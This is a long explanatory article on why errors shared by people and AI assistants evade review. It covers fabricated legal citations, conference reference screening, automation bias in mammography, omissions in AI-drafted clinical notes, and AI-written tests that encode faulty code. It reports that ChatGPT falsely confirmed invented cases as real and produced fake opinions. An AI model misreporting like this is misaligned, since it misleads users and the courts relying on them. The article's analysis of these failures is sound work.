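| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% |

The errors left after a person and an assistant have both checked the work tend to be hard to find, as with repeated checks by one model. If the person and the assistant each had the same chances of finding errors as a reviewer in this example, the next reviewer would find only about 14% of what remained. A 30% detection rate for errors in general can therefore be much too high for the errors that a pair has missed.

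Nguyen and colleagues ran OpenAIReview on six models, which individually caught between 33% and 71.6% of the planted errors. Together, the models caught 83.3%, well short of the over 99% they would have caught if they had missed errors independently. The other five models found only about two-fifths of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed.

Some of that shortfall may come from invalid planted errors rather than shared blind spots. When the researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, they judged 33 to be valid, 2 not to be errors at all and 5 to be ambiguous. If a model had wrongly labelled correct text as an error, every reviewer that rightly ignored it would be marked as having missed one. Such cases would leave most of the shortfall unexplained if they make up 5% of the benchmark, but could account for nearly all of it if the ambiguous ones are included. A sample of 40 is too small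 to show which estimate is more accurate.

Adding five models raised the detection rate by 11.7 percentage points, which may be worthwhile when an error would have serious consequences. The added models also produce more comments for someone to read, and the benchmark didn't measure how many of the extra comments were false alarms.

Adding a reviewer with different knowledge may help more than adding one with similar knowledge, because one specialist can easily spot errors that another finds hard to see. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which combined the results of randomised trials at medical journals, found that adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript, but found no clear benefit from training the existing reviewers.

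### What to keep from reviewers at first

What reviewers read before they form a view can also make them less independent, as it did with Allan Brooks's friends. Journals have tested several ways of withholding information, with mixed results.

Hiding the authors' names from reviewers seems to do little for error detection. In Godlee and colleagues' trial, the two groups that didn't know the authors found an average of 1.7 and 2.1 of the eight planted weaknesses, and the other groups averaged 1.8 or 1.9. Trials that graded the overall quality of reviews had mixed results. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990) reports a score of 3.5 out of 5 with the names hidden and 3.1 with them visible, but van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1998) found no difference large enough to matter to an editor.

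The case for hiding results from reviewers is stronger. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of an invented clinical trial that differed only in whether the main finding was positive. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) reports that 210 reviewers from two orthopaedics journals assessed them and were more likely to recommend publishing the positive version. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that each version contained five subtle errors. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference and 0.41 in the positive one. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* notes that its wording was identical in both.

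Reviewers' existing beliefs also affect their judgment. In *Publication Prejudices*, an older experiment, 75 reviewers judged manuscripts with the same procedures but different results, and were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theory. A pair that thinks it has made a discovery will usually have a positive result to show, and may well choose a reviewer who is sympathetic to it. Both make a missed error more likely. The findings of both experiments are a good reason to try having reviewers judge the methods before they see the results, though neither experiment tested this.

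Evidence about withholding the authors' reasoning from reviewers is less direct. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on models checking their own work. In a technique called Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them independently and then revises the draft, which reduces the number of unsupported statements. The paper also reports that models generally fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and may make it worse. None of the experiments with human reviewers randomly assigned which reviewers saw the authors' reasoning and compared how many errors each group found.

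There is still a good reason to withhold the finished argument from reviewers at first. Reviewers who start with it tend to check the steps that are there, and missing steps are the hardest flaws to notice. If they are given only the question and the raw material, they have to work out which steps the argument needs, and can then compare that list with the steps in the finished argument.

Reviewers eventually need to see the reasoning, because some errors are visible only in the details. Diósi could find the reversed transformation in Hsu's paper because he had the equations. A sensible order is to give reviewers the question and the data first, ask them to write down how they would answer the question and what could go wrong, and only then show them the results and the full argument. The conversation with the assistant can come last, if they need it at all. At the gym, a colleague given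 the two surveys without the manager's explanation would have had to ask what a zero meant.

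## Invented references in court filings and conference papers

A reviewer has to understand a study to find a flaw in it, but anyone can check whether a source in its bibliography exists by looking it up. In 2023, lawyers for a passenger who was suing the airline Avianca filed a brief without checking that the cases it cited existed. They had used ChatGPT for their research, and at least six of the court decisions they cited did not exist. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, and it had answered that they were.

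When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers at first defended them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such incidents, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

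### How a model invents a reference

Language models predict plausible text without checking it against sources, as Wilbur (2026) explains in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. References are easy to imitate because they have a fixed form. An American case citation gives the names of two parties, a volume number, the abbreviated name of a law report series, a page, a court and a year.

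Suppose a model writes that courts sometimes allow late claims against airlines. A citation often follows such a sentence in the legal texts it learned from, so the model produces one. A passenger's surname, an airline and a recent year all fit. If the training text mentions a real case often enough, the most likely details are the correct ones. If it doesn't, the model can still produce a name and numbers in the right form. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Science at LLM Speed*, describes such a reference as generated because "a plausible citation completed the paragraph".

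When a user asks a model whether a case it cited is real, the model generates its answer the same way it generated the citation. It is likely to answer "yes" because the conversation already treats the case as real. Unless the model can search a database, it has no new evidence for the second answer.

People accept these references partly because real and invented ones look the same. A volume and page number also make it seem that someone has had the source open. An order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) describes a lawyer who received drafts from his co-counsel on the day they were due. He read them in full and understood the arguments in general but didn't check the citations because none drew his attention.

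Invented references were common in early models. Meiklejohn cites a 2023 experiment by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references that two OpenAI models had generated for short literature reviews. They could not verify that the cited work existed for 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's. Many newer assistants can search for sources before they answer, which makes invented references less likely, but people and assistants can still cite a source without opening it.

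### Law firms whose reviews missed the errors

In April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI-generated errors. According to its letter, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reprints, the firm's lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use AI tools, and are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires them to check every citation they get from AI. The firm also had a procedure for reviewing citations, whether or not AI was involved.

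The Sullivan & Cromwell lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the AI rules, and the citation review missed the invented references. Another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) reports roughly 40 corrections across several documents and argues that people edit a draft less closely when AI has produced it. That would be a form of automation bias. But the review also missed mistakes that people seem to have made by hand, and Sullivan & Cromwell's letter doesn't identify who drafted or reviewed the motion.

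In January 2026, the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in a dispute over legal fees. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer who signed it also headed the firm's subcommittee on AI. To help draft and condense arguments, he used Perplexity Enterprise, a search tool that the firm was trying out under his direction but had not approved for general use. He left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal.

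Five days after the filing, the other side's lawyers told the court that the brief contained made-up citations, quotations and statements of law. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge, Lori Will (2026), wrote that lawyers cannot meet their duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". In November the court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

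Lawyers outside the firm that wrote the document caught the errors in both of these cases, and the airline's lawyers challenged the invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*. Opposing lawyers make good outside checkers because they gain from finding faults. Three cases can't show how often they succeed, though, because courts don't rule on invented references that nobody notices.

### How many cases courts have identified

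Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). An accusation from the other side is not enough for inclusion, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was suspected but never confirmed. Most entries involve fake citations, but the database also covers false quotations and other invented arguments.

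*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. By late November, Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, about half as many as at the third quarter's pace. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider the overall number very high. The latest figures could still rise as he finds more decisions. Courts can also take months to rule, as in the Delaware case, where a January brief led to a fine in November.

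The database can't show what share of filings contain invented references, because it counts only the ones that courts noticed and wrote about. It also covers the United States better than other countries, where court records are harder to obtain.

### How a conference screened its submissions

Conference papers have no opposing lawyers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, instead screened the submissions to its 2026 meeting for invented references. ICLR (2026), in *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, describes the procedure:

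1. A program extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and a web search. It flagged references that seemed not to exist or had badly wrong details.
2. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee groups of papers, examined the flagged references.
3. The program chairs, who run the selection of papers, checked all of the flagged references by hand. At least three people reviewed each paper that had one.
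4. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, whatever its scientific merit, and authors could appeal if they thought this was a mistake.

ICLR rejected 779 of its 19,525 valid submissions, or 4%, for rule violations of all kinds. The organisers say invented references partly explain why the total was higher than in earlier years, but they don't give a separate figure for them.

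They needed people in the process because the program raised many false alarms. For example, a search might not find a paper cited by an English translation of its title.

Even a small false-alarm rate creates a lot of work at this scale. Suppose the submissions contain a million references, of which 1,000 are invented. A program that catches 90% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones would produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8% of the flagged references would be invented, so rejecting papers based only on its flags would punish mostly innocent authors.

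The human checks protected authors from false accusations, but they couldn't catch an invented reference that the program hadn't flagged. ICLR doesn't estimate how many the program missed. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 300 of the submissions and published a list of 50 with at least one invented reference, each verified by a person. If those 300 were typical, about 3,250 submissions would have had the problem, four times the number that ICLR rejected for all violations combined. The sample may not have been typical, and authors withdrew 5,042 submissions during the process, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the screening could have missed many.

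Ordinary peer review does not reliably catch invented references, because reviewers mostly judge the argument, and an invented reference usually fits the argument well. GPTZero reports that some of the papers on its list had average review scores of 8 out of 10. At the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), reviewers spotted many invented references, and the organisers rejected the papers containing them. But ACL reports that a final check of the accepted papers found more than 100 that cited non-existent literature.

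### Why looking up a reference works

The contents of a court database or library catalogue don't depend on what a person and an assistant agree on. Whether a cited work exists is also an unusually simple question, because the answer is either yes or no.

An assistant and a database lookup make errors for different reasons. An assistant invents a reference because it sounds plausible, while a lookup misses a real one because the catalogue has a gap or lists the work under another title. A plausible name doesn't make an invented case more likely to appear in a court database. Their errors should therefore be only weakly correlated, though this is inferred from how they work, not measured.

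That advantage disappears if the assistant also supplies the record. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers submitted copies that looked like court opinions but came from the same assistant as the citations. Someone has to get the document from the court, the publisher or an independent database. An assistant can help find it, provided the user opens the record.

Checking citations to American cases can be quick and free. Hicks describes a tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that takes a citation and opens the matching case, and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Users should compare the case names as well as the numbers, since an invented case can be cited with the volume and page number of a real one.

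Failing to find a cited case or paper is weaker evidence than finding it, because no database is complete. A checker who can't find a reference should search elsewhere before accusing whoever cited it of inventing it.

Meiklejohn suggests asking of any check what information it adds, what unwelcome result it could produce, and which claim that result would disprove. Looking up a cited source adds information from an independent record, and the unwelcome result is that the record has no entry for the source. A missing entry would count against the claim that the source exists, but finding one doesn't show whether the source supports the sentence that cites it.

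### Real sources that don't support the claim

The Delaware case shows that errors can remain even when a lookup confirms that the cited cases exist. The day after the other side reported the fabricated quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. When the other side objected, he replied that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

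One of those authorities was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real decision from 2002. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that people who manage a company for others almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. Vice Chancellor Will found no such principle in the decision, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. Confirming that the case existed might have made the false claim look more credible.

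The correction also made the brief harder to check. Anyone can search an opinion for a quotation, which is almost as simple as looking up the case. Without the quotation marks, there are no exact words to search for, so a reader has to decide whether the whole decision supports the claim.

Lawyers in another New York case told the court that their lead lawyer had confirmed in the legal database LexisNexis that the cited cases were real (explanation reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). But nobody had compared the quotations with the opinions before filing.

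Even a case that a brief describes accurately is useless if a later court has overturned it. Hicks notes that commercial services called citators track this, so an outside record can help here too. Checking whether a source supports a claim, however, usually takes a careful reading.

It is harder to say how often briefs cite real cases for points those cases don't support. The best-known figure comes from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites. They found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Because this rate is per answer and combines false statements about the law with citations that don't support the statements they accompany, it doesn't measure the share of real cases in a brief that are miscited. The tools have also changed since the tests.

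Even a low error rate would be a problem in a long document. Suppose a brief cites 30 real cases, each with an independent 5% chance of not supporting the claim it is cited for. The chance that at least one fails to support its claim is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). Spot checks offer little protection. If two of the 30 citations are wrong, checking five at random has only a 31% chance of catching at least one.

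Reading every source takes time, and a reader who has already accepted the claim may find support for it in an ambiguous passage. To guard against this, someone can read the source before seeing the sentence that cites it, write down what the source establishes, and then compare the note with the sentence. For *Perconti*, the note would have described a dispute about the personal use of company money, and the mismatch would have been hard to overlook.

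## AI-assisted mammogram reading and clinical notes

A radiologist who sees an AI's assessment of a mammogram before making their own may see what it led them to expect, like a lawyer who reads a claim before reading the case it cites. This effect is easier to measure in mammography than in law because biopsies and later diagnoses can show which women had cancer.

### What wrong suggestions do to radiologists

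In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Category 2 means a harmless finding, and category 4 means one suspicious enough for a biopsy. The radiologists thought an AI had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which made the system look credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

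| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the last group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong. But the study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the study didn't use a real AI.

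Newer experiments have used real AI systems. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from Britain's national screening programme read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these alone and 39% with the AI.

The AI's false alarms did not make readers less accurate. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged when working alone, and 39% when using the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it had highlighted three areas. Its suspicion scores for those areas were no higher than 35%, which may have reassured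 the readers. However, all the readers used the AI in their second session. If they had become more reluctant by then to call women back for tests, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms even without the AI's influence.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That is a small change to explain such a large drop in detection. In another eye-tracking study, reported by RSNA, 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI support and spent longer looking at areas with real lesions. Both results would make sense if people look more closely at what an AI marks and less closely at the rest.

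An experiment in Milan, led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, tested whether it helps to read the mammogram before seeing the AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists each read 200 mammograms, and that the researchers had secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the wrong recommendation first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they assessed the mammogram first, they still changed their assessment to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Six radiologists are too few to show whether the order makes a small difference, but reading first gave little protection by itself.

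The researchers then added heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, and both rates fell to about 17%. The heatmap session always came last, so practice could explain some of the improvement. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns that a heatmap doesn't show why a part of the image influenced the AI, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

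Experience may protect against some errors more than others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 23% of those scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Their result is better than in the mammogram studies, but it is based on 30 ratings per group.

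### The Swedish screening trial

AI has nevertheless improved cancer detection in a screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading (p = 0.031). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer.

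In the AI-supported method that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the mammogram without the marks.

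Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 92% had a score that called for one reader and 7% had a score of 10. Using one reader for most women reduced readings by 44%. The women with a score of 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found.

Lång and colleagues deliberately used the AI's influence on radiologists, expecting them to miss fewer cancers when they knew a mammogram was high-risk and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. But this influence can also lead to shared errors. If the AI gives a low score to a mammogram that shows cancer, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist already knows the AI rated it low-risk. Without AI, a second radiologist would also have read it, though the two readings would not have been fully independent, because the second reader in this programme could see the first one's decision.

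### Later diagnoses as an outside check

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. If a radiologist and an AI both miss a tumour, it may keep growing until the woman notices a lump. A pathologist can then identify the cancer from a tissue sample without knowing how the radiologist or the AI read the mammogram.

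The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, or about 82 cases against 93. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded.

Some interval cancers aren't reading errors, because the tumour was invisible on the mammogram or grew afterwards. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had highly suspicious signs on the earlier images. Random assignment should put similar numbers of undetectable cancers in both groups, so a large enough difference in total interval cancers would still reveal a problem with the reading.

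Follow-up also helps to interpret the higher detection rate. The 80.5% is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval combined, that screening found. The published figures therefore imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer between screenings. Radiologists would probably have found some of the extra cancers at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

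Lång and colleagues raised this second concern about in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. In the early results, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers and the other group had 38. The final results are more encouraging, because the higher sensitivity held for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones.

The main drawback of follow-up is that it takes years. The trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and reported its interval cancer results in January 2026. By then, many hospitals could have been using different software.

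### Why AI can help on average and still hide errors

AI can help radiologists find most cancers while making the ones it misses harder for them to find, so the Swedish trial is consistent with the experiments in which AI gave wrong suggestions. Whether AI helps overall depends on how often it is wrong.

In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, and readers' detection rate on those 14 fell by 32 percentage points. To make up for that loss, the AI would have had to raise detection of the other 26 by more than 17 points. If it had missed only 8 cancers, with the same drop on those, a gain of more than 8 points on the other 32 would have been enough. An experiment with many AI errors can therefore show a net harm where ordinary screening would show a benefit, even if people respond to the AI in the same way.

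A higher overall detection rate is a good reason to use the AI, but a woman whose cancer gets a low score could still be worse off than if two radiologists had read her mammogram. The overall rate can't show whether this happens. To find out, a screening programme has to follow up the women with low scores and compare their interval cancers with those of similar women screened without AI.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, withheld the AI's results from radiologists for longer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI therefore couldn't influence the first readings, but radiologists could still dismiss its findings in the discussion. DOTmed reports that radiologists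 called back 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. They may have been right to dismiss many of the AI's findings, so the gap doesn't by itself show that they trusted it too little.

### Cancers that both radiologists and AI miss

Keeping the readings separate doesn't make the errors independent if some cancers are hard for everyone to see. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* compared an AI with pairs of radiologists on 1,254 breast cancers. The AI gave its top risk score to 92.7% of the 949 cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 40.0% of the 305 interval cancers.

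If anything below the top score counts as a miss, the AI and the radiologists missed the same 14.6% of the cancers, three times the 4.9% expected if they had failed independently. The error correlation φ is about 0.56, where 0 means independent failures and 1 means identical ones. Some of this overlap comes from tumours that weren't yet visible, which no reader could have found. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

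The AI could still have been a useful extra reader in Norway. It gave its top score to about 122 cancers that two radiologists had missed. But it also gave that score to 9.1% of the women whose screening was negative, so radiologists would have had to review many false alarms.

### Measuring the overlap in one hospital

Amoei and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that each hospital should measure how far its clinicians' errors overlap with a language model's before using the model. Their audit has four steps:

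1. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer.
2. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information.
3. Evaluators score both answers against a reference standard that they have chosen in advance.
4. They count the cases in which both were right, only one was wrong, or both were wrong.

The hospital then repeats the audit with clinicians using the model. The table's first column of figures comes from Amoei and colleagues' invented example of 1,000 cases. The second extends the example by assuming that clinicians correct half of the 80 errors that the model could have caught, but adopt a third of the model's own 60 errors, which is close to the rate in Milan.

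| | Before clinicians see the model's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 845 | 885 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 80 | 40 |
| Only the model wrong | 60 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 35 |

The clinicians' errors fall from 95 to 75, so the model has helped. But the number of cases in which the clinician and the model are both wrong rises from 15 to 35, and in those cases nobody sees a disagreement that would prompt a second look.

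When the clinician and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues recommend sending the case to a second clinician who has taken no part in it. In this example, if the hospital refers disagreements before the first clinician can change their answer, the second clinician reviews 140 cases, and even a perfect reviewer would leave 15 errors. If the hospital waits until afterwards, there are only 80 cases to review, but a perfect reviewer would leave 35 errors. Having the first clinician record an answer before seeing the model's preserves the disagreement even if they later adopt the model's answer. This is a better reason for reading first than the protection it gives against the AI's influence, which was slight in Milan.

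The model should also answer without seeing the clinician's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model listed every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first.

A study in *npj Digital Medicine* shows why the hospital also has to test people and the model together. The researchers describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review 10 past intensive care cases and rate how worried they were about each patient. Some participants saw an AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention.

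The nurses distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A 100% decline means that they no longer distinguished the two, and a larger decline means that they were more concerned about the non-emergencies than the emergencies. Without AI, the nurses had easily handled some of the cases that were difficult for the algorithm, so an audit that tested the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested that they would work well together.

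Training may not solve the problem. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors had received 20 hours of training on AI, but their accuracy still fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when a language model gave them wrong recommendations.

The audit is sensible, but its suggested pass mark is hard to use. In the example, the model and the clinicians were both wrong in 15 of the 1,000 cases, 2.1 times the 7 or so expected if their errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model above a threshold such as 1.2 times. Yet a hospital could reasonably want this model, because it gave the right answer in 80 of the 95 cases that clinicians got wrong, compared with about 88 if the errors had been independent.

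Conversely, a good model can fail an audit by chance. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct answer for 20,000 cases, but the raw counts from a smaller audit would still be informative.

Evaluators also need to choose the reference standard carefully. If they rely on another clinician's opinion, a misconception shared by that clinician, the original reader and the AI will count as a correct answer. Biopsies and later diagnoses avoid this problem where available. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit of its own cases, so its value in practice is still untested.

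### Mistakes in AI-drafted messages and notes

Doctors also use AI to draft text, and a wrong sentence may persuade them as much as a wrong mammogram rating. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not deal with the errors adequately.

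This is close to the detection rate of the BMJ's reviewers, even though a reply to a patient is much shorter than a research paper. But the study covered only four errors and included no drafts labelled as a colleague's work, so it can't show whether the AI made the physicians less careful.

Other tools, called AI scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the medical record. Their most common mistake is leaving something out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Companies often check such notes with a second language model that reads the transcript and looks for problems, so Fox and colleagues tested whether these AI judges detect omissions.

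Researchers built 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair had one sound note and one with a single planted error, either a missing fact or a false or altered one. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score; guessing at random would score 50%. Across eight designs, the judges scored 79% to 94% on false or altered facts and 50% to 63% on omissions. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several answers did not make the judges usefully better at finding omissions.

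Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. Suppose a patient says that penicillin gives them a rash, and the note doesn't mention it. A judge checking whether anything is missing has no passage to check. If it first lists the facts in the transcript, it can check whether the note records a penicillin allergy, which is a question with a definite answer.

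This approach worked better but still missed most omissions. A system that checked each fact separately caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. In one example, the examination section leaves out an important finding, but the doctor's conclusion still refers to it.

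People may be better than AI judges at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and others in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI scribes, says instead that omissions may be especially hard for people to notice. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result may not apply to omissions, because a misheard word often looks wrong on the page, while a note with a missing allergy can read perfectly well.

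A doctor can check a note against the recording, which serves as the outside record, and listing the important facts before opening the draft should make omissions easier to see. In a separate audit, Fox and colleagues found that two of three commercial scribes had documented physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A transcript can expose that mistake, but it can't show what a doctor saw during a real examination and never said aloud.

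## Programs whose code and tests come from the same assistant

Software is easier to check than clinical notes because anyone can run a program and see what it does. Programmers write tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. AI assistants now often write both the code and its tests. If an assistant misunderstands the request, it can make the same mistake in both, and every test will pass even though the code is wrong.

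### How a wrong program passes its tests

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an assistant for a function that works out a customer's total, with 20% tax and £10 off for a voucher. The owner wants the £10 to come off before tax but doesn't say so. The assistant adds the tax first:

```python
def total(price):
    return price * 1.20 - 10
```

The owner then asks for tests, and the assistant writes two:

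```python
assert total(100) == 110
assert total(50) == 50
```

Both tests pass. But on the owner's reading, a £100 order should cost (100 − 10) × 1.2 = £108, and a £50 order should cost £48. Every customer with a voucher pays £2 too much, the tax on the £10 discount. If the voucher had been for 10% off, the ambiguity would have been harmless, because the total is £108 whether the discount or the tax is applied first.

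Running a test is an objective check, but only of what the test asserts. These two tests would catch a slip such as typing 1.02 instead of 1.20, even if the owner and the assistant were both sure the code was right. But they assert that a £100 order costs £110, and that figure came from the assistant's reading of the request. More tests based on the same reading would also pass, even if that reading is wrong.

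### Tests written with and without sight of the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often AI-written tests catch faults in AI-written code. They collected faulty programs that five smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had written for short programming tasks. They then had the model write tests either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one containing only the original request. A test counted as finding the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

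Tests written in the same conversation as the code found 14% of the faults, while tests written from the request alone found 25%. The difference was statistically significant for all five models. Both kinds of test ran 95% to 99% of the lines of code on average, so line coverage, the usual measure of thorough testing, didn't reveal the difference.

The likely reason is that the expected results were wrong. Tests written from the request alone found the most faults, although they often triggered faulty behaviour less than the other tests did. In the shop, `total(100)` triggers the fault, but the test expects the faulty answer. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which a model treats the faulty code's behaviour as intended and writes a test that requires it.

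Once the models had the code, also giving them the request made little difference. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests when it checked its own tests as when it was given only the request, but those tests found fewer faults.

More capable models may not avoid the problem. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that models that wrote a larger number of effective tests from correct code also tended to write a larger number of misguided tests from faulty code (a correlation of 0.90). Some models may write more tests overall, but the correlation was still 0.72 when the researchers compared proportions instead of numbers.

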